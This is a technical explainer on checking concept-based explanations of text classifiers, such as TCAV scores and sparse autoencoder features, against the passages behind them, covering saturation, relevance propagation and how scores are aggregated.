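# Checking concept-based explanations of text classifiers against the passages that drive them

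## Concept scores for text classifiers and the passages behind them

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's decisions in terms of familiar ideas, such as "threat" or "negative emotion", instead of single words or the numbers inside the model. For a text classifier, which assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, the explanation is usually one number per concept, showing how much the concept matters to the choice of a given category. That number summarises many passages, and readers can check it against them.

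*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), for image classifiers. The paper already includes a check of concepts against individual examples, with pictures in place of passages. In TCAV, an analyst gathers example pictures of a concept and computes from them a *concept vector*, a direction in the model's internal representation that stands for the concept. Kim and colleagues built one from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank a separate set of stripe pictures by similarity. The top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits and ties. When they ranked pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women in neckties.

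No importance score would have revealed this. A score for the CEO concept measures how strongly the vector affects a class, and it would be the same whether the vector represented executives or the cloth they wear. Someone had to look at the pictures to tell the difference. That check was informal and did not measure how often sorting pictures this way gives sensible results.

### From a passage to a class score

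Most concept-based work on text classification concerns encoders, networks that read a whole text at once and turn it into a list of numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set the pattern in *BERT*, where they pretrained a network on unlabelled text and showed that adding one output layer turns it into a classifier.

The passage first goes through a tokenizer, which splits it into words and pieces of words and puts a special classification token in front. Each token starts as a vector, and each layer of the network updates every vector with information from the others. In the standard version, as *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes it, there are 12 layers, each vector has 768 numbers, and a text can have at most 512 tokens. The final vector of the classification token serves as the *representation* of the whole passage. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's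 Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the last step as

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W r + b)$$

where $r$ is the representation of passage $x$, and $W$ and $b$ hold the weights and offsets of the output layer, one row per class. The quantities $Wr + b$ are the raw class scores, or logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. A news classifier that Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use as their running example produces four such scores, for world news, sports, business and science or technology, and the highest one decides the label.

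Large language models can also classify text from a written instruction, with no special training, but encoders are still used partly because they are cheaper. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks. The encoders' accuracy was competitive and often better, and their cost and delay were one to two orders of magnitude lower. Stronger language models have appeared since, so the accuracy comparison is dated. Encoders with public weights also give analysts access to the representation and its effect on the class score, which concept methods require.

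The 768 numbers have no names. A concept method tries to attach a human idea to a direction among them.

### Learning a concept vector

The analyst begins with *concept examples*, texts chosen to define the concept that the vector will represent. They need not come from the classifier's training data, and they are separate from the texts whose classification the analyst wants to explain. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, builds a concept of "positive adjectives" from seven-token snippets in which a phrase like "so good" is surrounded by neutral filler. The phrase's position varies between snippets so that the concept does not depend on it. The tutorial uses random lines of poetry for contrast.

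The analyst then runs both sets through the text classifier and records each text's representation at a chosen layer. Next, the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of representations with a flat boundary. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the concept examples. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which applies the method to automatic grading of spoken language, treats a vector as uninformative if the linear classifier cannot separate the two sets better than chance.

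A vector that separates the two sets of texts well may still not represent the intended concept. The boundary depends on the random texts as well as the concept examples, and Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept activation vectors* that the rather arbitrary choice of random texts can change the vector a great deal. The concept examples can also mislead. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a guide from the Google research group PAIR, gives the hypothetical example of an analyst who defines "music" by collecting every film-review sentence that contains the word. If all those sentences are glowing, the vector will partly represent praise, and "music" will seem to push reviews towards the positive class. As with the pinstripe check, PAIR recommends sorting the dataset by similarity to the vector and checking whether the order makes sense.

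### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses that concept for its prediction. The linear classifier's accuracy is evidence of encoding. To measure use, TCAV computes the *sensitivity* of the class score, which is how fast the score rises when the passage's representation moves slightly along the concept vector.

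Write $f(x)$ for the representation of passage $x$ at the chosen layer, $h_k$ for the part of the network that turns a representation into the score for class $k$, and $v_C$ for the vector of concept $C$. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k(f(x))$ lists how much the class score would change per unit of change in each number of the representation. Its dot product with the concept vector is the sensitivity, which is the rate at which the class score changes as the representation moves in the concept's direction. In a toy example, the representation has two numbers and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). A passage with gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. A passage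 with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same step lowers it.

The *TCAV score* counts the passages with positive sensitivity. If $X_k$ is the set of passages of class $k$, then

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

The two toy passages together would give a score of 0.5. A score near 1 is usually taken to mean that the concept mostly pushes towards the class, a score near 0 that it mostly pushes away, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent influence. Kim and colleagues also retrain the vector many times against different random examples and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The formula ignores the size of each sensitivity, and there are other ways to add sensitivities up.

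PAIR applied the procedure to a BERT sentiment classifier, using 28 review sentences containing "acting", "actor" or "actress" to define a concept. This concept scored about 0.91 for the positive class, while "music" did not differ significantly from concepts made of random sentences. From the 0.91, an analyst would conclude that talk of acting pushes this classifier towards a favourable verdict, but could not tell whether the 28 sentences were mostly favourable themselves.

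If the concept vector is defined in the last representation and the output layer is linear, as in the equation for BERT above, the gradient of the class score is the row of $W$ for that class. The gradient and the sensitivity are then the same for every passage, so under this formula a single concept vector can only score 0 or 1. Passages can differ in sensitivity only if there is a nonlinear step between the representation and the class score.

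### Sparse autoencoder features

TCAV can test only the concepts that an analyst thinks to define. A *sparse autoencoder*, the second common source of concepts, extracts directions from the model without labels, and people name them afterwards. The AI company Anthropic did much to establish this approach for language models. Its *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 of these directions.

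A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer. It takes in a representation $r$, usually that of a single token, and tries to rebuild it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, r + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{r} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes $\hat{r}$ closely match $r$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The hidden layer is much wider than the representation, so the network has many directions available but may use only a few at a time. Each entry of $z$ is a *feature*. Its value, the activation, measures how strongly the feature is present in the token, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. For the news classifier, Kerrigan and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on representations of 768 numbers and allowed eight active features per token. When several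 tokens in an article activate a feature, their tool uses the highest activation to plot the article.

Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by reading its *top-activating passages*, those in which the feature is most strongly present, and looking for what they share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which a reader would label mathematics. Another responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which a reader would label misspelling. Autoencoders commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers now give the passages to a language model to label. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, the labelling model gets up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's active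 range.

A passage read without its context can seem to explain more than it does. Five doctoral students who tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool often wanted the full article, because the tool showed only a few tokens around the peak activation. Pasting a displayed snippet back into the tool did not always reproduce the activation, since words outside the snippet had contributed to it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

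A feature also needs some link to the classifier's decisions to count as important. For example, Kerrigan and colleagues rank features by the percentage of their activating articles that the model labels as sports. One feature near the sports class responds to match statistics, which is reassuring. However, the percentage measures only correlation, so a feature could rank high even if the classifier doesn't use it.

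### An early case in text: implicit and explicit abuse

TCAV was first used on images. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) were among those who applied it to text, in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*. They asked whether abuse classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic would detect the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. Some of that abuse was explicit, with insults or profanity. The rest was implicit and could be recognised only with knowledge of the pandemic, as in the tweet "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

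The classifiers used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. One of them, trained on Wikipedia comments, reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.69 on a mostly explicit set of tweets and 0.27 on a mostly implicit set. To explain the gap, Nejadgholi and colleagues defined each kind of abuse with 100 example tweets, drawing the implicit ones from two datasets, and computed TCAV scores for the abusive class.

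| Classifier's training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit, East-Asian Prejudice dataset | Implicit, COVID-HATE dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments (pre-pandemic) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| General Twitter abuse (pre-pandemic) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Tweets about East Asia (pandemic) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

None of the four implicit scores for the pre-pandemic classifiers differed significantly from the score of a random set of tweets. This fits the accuracy gap well, since these classifiers respond to explicit abuse but miss implicit abuse.

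The scores do not mean quite what the original formula would suggest, because Nejadgholi and colleagues changed the procedure. They found that with a trained linear classifier, the results varied so much with the choice of random texts that they could not reproduce them. Instead, they made each concept vector by averaging the representations of five concept examples, with nothing subtracted for contrast, and repeated this 1,000 times per concept. Random tweets score 0.00 under this procedure, not 0.5, so a zero in the table is the baseline and does not show that implicit abuse pushes the classifier away from the abusive label. Nejadgholi and colleagues note that a zero can also arise because the concept examples have too little in common.

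They also computed sensitivities on 2,000 random tweets instead of abusive ones, because they had seen that the choice of input texts made little difference. The spread of the scores may explain why. For general hate speech, the classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had a mean score of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.41. Scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.43, and only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. Most of the 1,000 vectors must therefore have scored close to 0 or 1, much as they would with a linear output layer. This makes the 0.75 closer to a proportion of concept vectors than a proportion of passages. About three in four vectors raised the abuse score for nearly every tweet, and the others raised it for almost none.

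A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the vectors captured something real. Nejadgholi and colleagues added each new tweet to a small set of explicit examples and recomputed the score, treating a drop as a sign that the tweet was implicit. They picked 3,000 training tweets this way and retrained the Wikipedia classifier with them. Its F1 score on the mostly implicit set rose from 0.27 to 0.61, while its score on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.82. Choosing the tweets the classifier was least confident about raised the first score to 0.54 at best. The classifier got the tweet about "wuhanvirus" right only after retraining. Later the same year, *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) used the method to test how a toxicity classifier handles positive and negative sentiment.

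A person who read the 2,000 random tweets behind the 0.96 score would find little anti-Asian abuse in them. Sensitivity measures how a push towards the concept would change the class score, so it can be high in a passage where the concept is absent. Sorting by presence brings up different passages, which may show abuse or only features associated with it. The score indicates that the concept matters to the classifier, but leaves open whether the passages contain it.

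## What it takes for a passage to support a concept's importance

A concept can also be strongly present in a passage without influencing how the classifier labels that passage. To recognise such a case, an analyst needs the concept's contribution and effect in addition to presence and sensitivity. The analyst computes all four for each passage separately.

### Four quantities for one passage

In the notation of the previous section, with the concept vector $v_C$ scaled to length 1, the *presence* of the concept is how far the representation $f(x)$ points along that vector:

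$$a_C(x) = f(x) \cdot v_C$$

For a sparse autoencoder feature, the activation measures presence. Kim and colleagues sorted their pictures by cosine similarity, which is presence divided by the length of the representation. Sorting by presence can give a different order if the representations differ in length.

Sensitivity is the directional derivative $S_{C,k}(x)$ from the previous section. The *contribution* is presence multiplied by sensitivity:

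$$c_{C,k}(x) = a_C(x)\, S_{C,k}(x)$$

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of this form for language models, multiplying a feature's activation by a term for how strongly the feature's direction raises the score of a particular output word.

The *effect* of removing the concept is the class score as it stands minus the class score without the concept:

$$E_{C,k}(x) = h_k(f(x)) - h_k\big(f(x) - a_C(x)\, v_C\big)$$

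The last term is the score after an analyst subtracts the concept's part of the representation and leaves the rest unchanged. An analyst can also rewrite the passage without the concept, which may give a different result.

Contribution estimates how much the class score would change if the concept's presence fell to zero, assuming that the score changes at a constant rate as presence falls. The estimate is exact when the class score is a linear function of the representation.

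The formulas also assume that a concept is absent when its presence value is zero. This is reasonable for sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive most of the time. For a concept vector, zero only means that the representation is perpendicular to the vector, and ordinary texts without the concept may have values well above or below zero. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), a method for images, addresses this by using random examples to set the bottom of the scale.

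### A class score with a ceiling

Suppose the class score depends on a concept's presence $a$ through $h(a) = \min(a, 5)$, so it rises one for one with $a$ up to 5 and then stays constant. Four passages have presences of 9, 4, 1 and 0.

| Passage | Presence | Class score | Sensitivity | Contribution | Effect of full removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
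| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the concept is "threat", A might be a letter with a threat in every line and D a recipe. A has zero sensitivity because one more threat would not raise its score. A first threat would raise D's score, so D has as much sensitivity as any passage. Presence and effect both rank A first. Contribution ranks B first and ties A with D for last, even though A's score comes entirely from the concept.

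The problem with A is *saturation*. The class score has levelled off, so its slope at that point no longer reflects how it got there. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses a standard example of this, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Smooth curves behave similarly. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a feature raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient and the gradient times the input are both about 0.034.

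A text classifier's output saturates whenever an analyst uses the probability of a class instead of its raw score. If the raw scores of two classes differ by 9, the probability of the leading class is above 0.999, and its slope with respect to that difference is about 0.0001. A very confident prediction can therefore be almost insensitive to the concept that produced it.

One remedy is to average the slope over the route from the concept's absence to its current presence, instead of taking the slope at the end. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced this method as integrated gradients. For passage A, the slope is 1 over the first five units of presence and 0 over the last four. The average is 5/9, and multiplying it by 9 gives 5, the true effect. De Santis and colleagues adapted the method to concepts. Their route starts from an all-zero representation, so it changes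 everything in the representation at once. The result estimates the concept's share, which may not equal the effect of removing the concept alone.

Another remedy is to move far enough along the concept vector to capture the curve in the class score. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) moved the representation a fixed distance along the vector and recorded the change in the score. They tested this on a classifier of lymph node images, trained on data where cancerous tissue had higher contrast. To measure how much contrast mattered for each image, they altered its contrast by 3% and ran the network again. They then compared the resulting ranking of images with each method's ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree fully and around 0 when they are unrelated. The fixed step scored 0.85 and TCAV's sensitivity scored −0.09, so for single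 images the sensitivity was no better than chance.

A step towards the concept still measures the effect of adding more of it, whereas removal measures how much of the present score comes from it. Adding 10 units of presence to passages A to D raises their scores by 0, 1, 4 and 5 respectively, the reverse of their order by removal.

### Extracts that illustrate the wrong number

If A to D were all the passages of a class, the TCAV score would be 0.75, since three of the four have positive sensitivity. To illustrate this score, an analyst would probably print the top-activating passage, which is A. But A is the only passage that doesn't count towards the 0.75, while the recipe does. Both the score and the passage would be correct, but a reader would naturally take the passage as an example of what the score measures, even though the passage was chosen by activation and the score is based on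 sensitivity.

When a linear output layer acts directly on the representation, sensitivity is the same for every passage. If it is also positive, presence, contribution and effect all rank the passages in the same order, so the top-activating passages are also the ones where the concept adds most to the class score. When the representation comes from an earlier layer, or the output is a probability, an analyst has to check whether the rankings agree.

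Even without saturation, a large presence does not make a concept important to a decision. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) makes this argument about post-hoc concept bottleneck models, a type of image classifier. Such a model converts a picture into a list of values, each measuring a concept's presence along its concept vector, and computes each class score as a weighted sum of those values. A concept's local importance, or its importance for one picture, is its weight multiplied by its value. A concept with a value of 8 and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.8 to the score, while one with a value of 2 and a weight of 3 adds 6, so ranking them by value alone would put them in the wrong order.

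Aysel and colleagues tested the three possible rankings on photographs of 200 kinds of birds. People had labelled the photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. For each photograph, Aysel and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked concept was among its labels.

| Concepts ranked by | Top concept is in the picture |
|---|---|
| Value | 84.3% |
| Weight × value | 49.3% |
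| Weight | 39.2% |

Ranking concepts by value looks best to anyone checking the pictures, but it ignores the weights that help determine the class. Ranking them by the product of value and weight does account for the decision, but about half the time it picks out a concept that is absent from the picture. For example, the most important concept for an American redstart with a black throat was "white throat".

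Aysel and colleagues attribute such failures to correlations between concepts and other features, so that a vector for hooves may partly represent four-legged grazing animals. Multiplying two negative numbers could also produce them. If "white throat" has a negative value for this bird and a negative weight for its species, the product is positive, and the lack of a white throat counts in favour of the redstart. The classifier would then be using the concept sensibly, but reporting it as "white throat" would be confusing. The percentages come from one set of bird photographs and do not show how often each explanation applies. The distinction between value and importance holds for any classifier that weights its concepts, including one for text.

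In language models, the features that detect something can also differ from those that change the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 sparse autoencoder features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the words that its direction promotes. They then measured how often its top-activating tokens were on that list, and whether amplifying the feature made those words more likely. Features rarely scored high on both measures. One responded to "primary", but amplifying it did not usefully steer the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Amplifying another made the model write about hair, although none of that feature's top-activating tokens were on its list of hair words. These models were generating text, not classifying it, but the same caution applies to classifiers, because the passages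 that activate a feature may be weak evidence of what it does to the output.

### Selecting passages by relevance

An analyst can rank passages by how much the concept mattered to the prediction instead of by the concept's presence. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They call their ranking relevance maximization and the usual one activation maximization.

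Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and works backwards through the network. Each unit has a share of the score, called its relevance, and the method divides that share among the units in the layer below in proportion to what they supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ supplied to unit $j$. The shares in each layer add up to the same total. Concept Relevance Propagation follows only the part that passes through the units for a chosen concept. The total of that part is the concept's relevance for the given input and class, so the same concept can have different top examples for different classes.

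Achtibat and colleagues use two units with weights of opposite sign to show how a concept's activation and relevance can differ. In a text version of their example, suppose one unit detects insults, another detects quotation, and a third computes ReLU(insult − quotation) and passes the result to the "abusive" class. A news report that quotes a string of insults has an insult activation of 9 and a quotation activation of 10. The third unit outputs zero, so both inputs get zero relevance. A rude comment with an insult activation of 4 and a quotation activation of 1 gives an output of 3, and the formula assigns a relevance of 4 to insult and −1 to quotation. The news report therefore ranks first by insult activation, while the comment ranks first by insult relevance.

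In an image network, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the average activation and average relevance of the units in one channel. For a single strongly active unit, the correlation across pictures was 0.55. In another network, one channel responded most strongly to a picture of an ambulance, where it accounted for 0.8% of the relevance and ranked 27th among the channels in its layer. It was most relevant for a picture of an alligator, where it accounted for 5.1% and ranked second. Its strongest activations suggested brightly coloured vehicles and coarse patterns, but the network used it more to recognise scaly grey reptiles.

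Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets of examples, since one shows what activates a unit most and the other shows where the network uses it. The same applies to passages. If the news report appears only in the activation ranking, an analyst learns that the concept unit detects quoted insults and that the classifier gives them little weight.

The method was tested on images and time series, but its components also exist for text. *CRANE* (2026) passes relevance back to individual neurons in language models and combines it over the tokens of a text, giving each neuron one value per text. It was built to find neurons specific to one language, but an analyst could use the same values to rank passages.

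*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) made an early comparison of activation and attribution, a gradient-based counterpart of relevance, on text, though it used them to select neurons rather than passages. Each criterion selected about four neurons per fact. For pairs of facts about different relations, the sets chosen by activation shared 1.92 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for the sets chosen by attribution. The activation sets overlapped more because they included many neurons that respond to facts in general.

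A unit's relevance can still differ from its effect on the output. In the rude comment, the insult unit has a relevance of 4, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 3. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where relevance depends on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying the first two numbers first, the three inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24.

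You and colleagues also compared token relevance with the effect of masking each token in BERT classifiers for two sentiment datasets, SST and IMDB. One current version of relevance propagation had correlations with the measured effects of 0.22 on SST and 0.25 on IMDB, and a simpler version had correlations of 0.52 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had correlations of about zero, so a method that is exact for a single concept on a simple curve can fail badly when it attributes a prediction to the individual words of a text. Relevance did much better when You and colleagues deleted tokens cumulatively, in order of relevance. On that test, it separated important tokens from unimportant ones better than the single-token effects did. Relevance is therefore a reasonable way to choose which passages to read, but a high value does not establish that the prediction depends on the concept.

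### Three conditions for support

A passage *supports* the claim that a concept raises the score of a class if it meets three conditions:

1. A reader finds the concept in the passage.
2. The concept, and not something that accompanies it, is what raises the passage's score on the concept vector.
3. The classifier's output for that passage depends on the concept, so that the class score would fall without it.

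For a concept that is supposed to lower the class score, the last condition is that the score would rise.

Reading the passage shows only whether the concept is present. The answer depends on the reader, since someone who had never heard of the pandemic would not find abuse in a tweet about "wuhanvirus". Requiring the concept to be present still rules out the pinstripes that scored high on the CEO concept, because no one would find an executive in them.

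A passage can contain the concept but score high for another reason. In the film reviews where every mention of music comes with praise, the praise may be raising the score. One way to check is to edit the passage. The presence score should fall when only the remarks about music are removed, and stay high when only the praise is removed. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that a feature's activations do not always show which tokens caused it to fire, so they trace the activation back through the model and display only the tokens that contributed to it.

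The classifier may also represent a concept correctly without using it. In the news report with quoted insults, a reader finds the insults and they raise the passage's score on the concept, but the output does not depend on them. Only experiments that remove or alter the concept can show whether the classifier uses it.

If the presences in the earlier example come from real threats, A, B and C all support the claim that threats raise the class score, and A supports it most strongly despite its zero sensitivity and zero contribution. D gives no support, even though it counts towards the TCAV score. Dependence here means that the score changes, whether or not the label does. If the classifier applied the label at a score of 2, removing the threats would change the labels of A and B, but C would be unlabelled with or without its one mild threat.

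### Irony, quotation and long documents

Whether a passage supports a concept's importance can depend on how the concept is worded, as irony shows. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the complaint "Wonderful, another three hours on hold" positive because of the first word. The passage fails the first condition for the concept "praise", because a reader finds no praise in it, but it can meet all three conditions for "words of praise". If it does, it is good evidence that the classifier responds to praising words whether or not the writer means them. Filing the passage under "praise" would hide the classifier's mistake.

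A passage can support a claim about what drives a classifier's output even when that output is wrong. Suppose a user writes to a moderator, "He called me a worthless idiot, please remove his post", and a classifier wrongly marks the message as abusive because of the insult. The message still supports the claim that insults raise the abuse score, because it contains an insult, the insult raises the concept score, and the output depends on the insult. It would not support a claim about the writer's hostility, because the writer is reporting an insult, not making one.

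How a long document ranks for a concept depends on how the method combines the scores of its parts. If one sentence in a 40-sentence letter contains a threat with a presence of 8 and the others have none, the letter has a maximum of 8 and an average of 0.2. A second letter with a vaguely menacing tone, and a presence of 0.5 in every sentence, ranks below the first by maximum but above it by average. Achtibat and colleagues found that this choice also matters for images. One channel's examples were mostly maritime scenes when they summed activations and mostly dogs' legs when they took the maximum.

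Whichever rule an analyst uses, the threatening sentence supports a claim about the letter only if the letter's score depends on it. Comparing the letter's scores with and without the sentence is a better test of this than scoring the sentence alone, because the rest of the letter may offset the sentence's effect. A threat in the last paragraph may also lie beyond BERT's 512-token limit and so never reach the classifier.

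The condition about dependence is harder to apply when a letter contains two serious threats. If each has a presence of 9 and the class score is again the smaller of 5 and their total presence, deleting either threat leaves the score at 5, but deleting both lowers it to zero. The condition therefore has to cover all mentions of the concept in the passage together. The same problem arises between concepts. If a threat and an insult are each enough for the maximum abuse score, removing only one changes nothing, so an analyst has to remove both to see that the output depends on either.

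## How importance scores are added up, and when a few passages decide them

An importance score combines values from hundreds or thousands of passages into one number. Depending on the rule for combining them, a single passage can barely change that number or can determine it entirely. An analyst has to know the rule before deciding how much a few passages can explain about the score.

### Counting positive sensitivities

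Schnoor and colleagues treat the TCAV score as an average of yes-or-no values, one for each passage. A single passage therefore adds at most $1/|X_k|$ to the score, where $|X_k|$ is the number of passages. Among 1,000 passages, five can change the score by at most 0.005, however strongly the concept affects the classifier's output on them, so a few unusual passages in the evaluated set cannot produce a high TCAV score.

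The drawback is that a sensitivity of 0.0001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 20. Kim and colleagues pointed out that their score depends only on the sign and that an analyst could use a measure that accounts for size. Zero and negative sensitivities also count the same, so a score of 0 can mean that the concept works against the class or that it has no effect.

A TCAV score can mislead even when every input has positive sensitivity to the concept. *Cause and Effect* (2021) describes an image classifier trained on captioned pictures of cats and dogs. No dog picture had the caption "cat", so the training data did not make that caption evidence of a dog. Yet at the layer tested, the "dog" class had positive sensitivity to the caption "cat" for every picture in the evaluation set, which would give a TCAV score of 1.

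Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing each vote with a soft vote, $\Phi(\alpha S_{C,k}(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A sensitivity far from zero still counts as almost 0 or 1, but one close to zero counts as about 0.5. As $\alpha$ grows, the vote moves away from 0.5 more quickly and the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score. One passage still contributes at most $1/|X_k|$ to the score.

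### When everything above the layer is linear

All the votes are the same if every step between the chosen layer and the class score is linear, as with BERT's output layer. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove the general case. If $w_k$ holds the combined weights of those steps for class $k$, it is also the gradient for every passage, so

$$S_{C,k}(x) = w_k \cdot v_C \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_k \cdot v_C > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

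The formula no longer includes the passages, so an analyst would get the same score from one passage, ten thousand, or passages of a different class. Aslam and colleagues use this as a shortcut, computing a single dot product instead of running every passage through the network.

The linear case also occurs in image networks such as ResNet, where a linear layer follows the final averaging step. Several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so adding more does not change this. In the linear case, the mean contribution equals $w_k \cdot v_C$ times the average presence, so it still depends on the passages, but only through their presence.

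Aslam and colleagues also propose using the score from the last layer before the output as a stand-in for scores from slightly earlier layers. They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference in TCAV scores. Across five datasets, including a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, agreement stayed mostly above 0.75 for up to four layers further back. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if the last layer's scores are all 0 or 1, a layer with a score of 0.5 for every concept would have an agreement of 0.5.

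In the linear case, the concept examples matter far more than the evaluated passages because they determine the concept vector. Suppose an analyst computes this vector by subtracting the mean representation of some random texts, (0, 0), from the mean representation of 50 concept examples. Of these examples, 47 have the representation (−0.1, 1) and three outliers have (2, 1). The class weights are (1, 0). Without the outliers, the vector is (−0.1, 1), the sensitivity is −0.1 and the TCAV score is 0. With them, the vector is (0.026, 1), the sensitivity is 0.026 and the score is 1.

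Three texts have reversed the result for every passage in the collection. This was possible only because the concept had little effect on the class, but the share of positive signs does not show that either. In a nonlinear network, the same vector still enters every passage's sensitivity, so a fault in the concept examples affects all the sensitivities together. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, call the small set of concept examples a single point of failure. They showed on image classifiers that slight, deliberate changes to those examples can make an important concept look unimportant.

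### Means, maxima and the effective number of passages

Scores that take size into account remove the limit on what one passage can do. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, introduced a magnitude version of TCAV, which adds up the positive sensitivities and divides by the number of all passages:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{\mathrm{mag}} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X,\ S(x) > 0} S(x)$$

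They call the ordinary TCAV score TCAV_dir, for direction. Because TCAV_mag leaves out negative sensitivities, it is above zero even for a concept with no consistent influence. If half the passages have a sensitivity of 1 and half have −1, TCAV_mag is 0.5, while the mean of all the sensitivities is 0. TCAV_mag therefore means little until an analyst compares it with the values for random concepts.

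The mean contribution averages presence times sensitivity instead of sensitivity alone, and again one passage can outweigh all the others. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a maximum instead of a mean. It computes a concept's contribution for each text and defines the concept's global importance for a class as the largest contribution among the training texts that the model assigns to that class. One passage alone determines this score, and adding more texts can never lower it. A maximum is easy to check, though, because an analyst can print the one passage behind it.

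An example with 1,000 passages shows how much these rules can differ. In this example, the presence is 1 in every passage, so contribution equals sensitivity and the mean contribution equals TCAV_mag. Concept A contributes 0.10 in every passage, while concept B contributes 20 in five passages and 0.0001 in the other 995. Both have a mean contribution of 0.10.

The *effective number of passages* measures how widely a total is spread:

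$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_x c(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x c(x)^2}$$

Survey statisticians use the same formula to calculate the effective size of a weighted sample. The result equals the number of passages if they all contribute equally, and 1 if a single passage contributes everything. For concept A, the sum is 100 and the sum of squares is 10, so the result is 100² / 10 = 1,000. For concept B, the sum is about 100 and the sum of squares is 2,000, so the result is about 5.

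| | A | B | A without its top five | B without its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| TCAV score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum contribution | 0.10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Effective number of passages | 1,000 | 5 | 995 | 995 |

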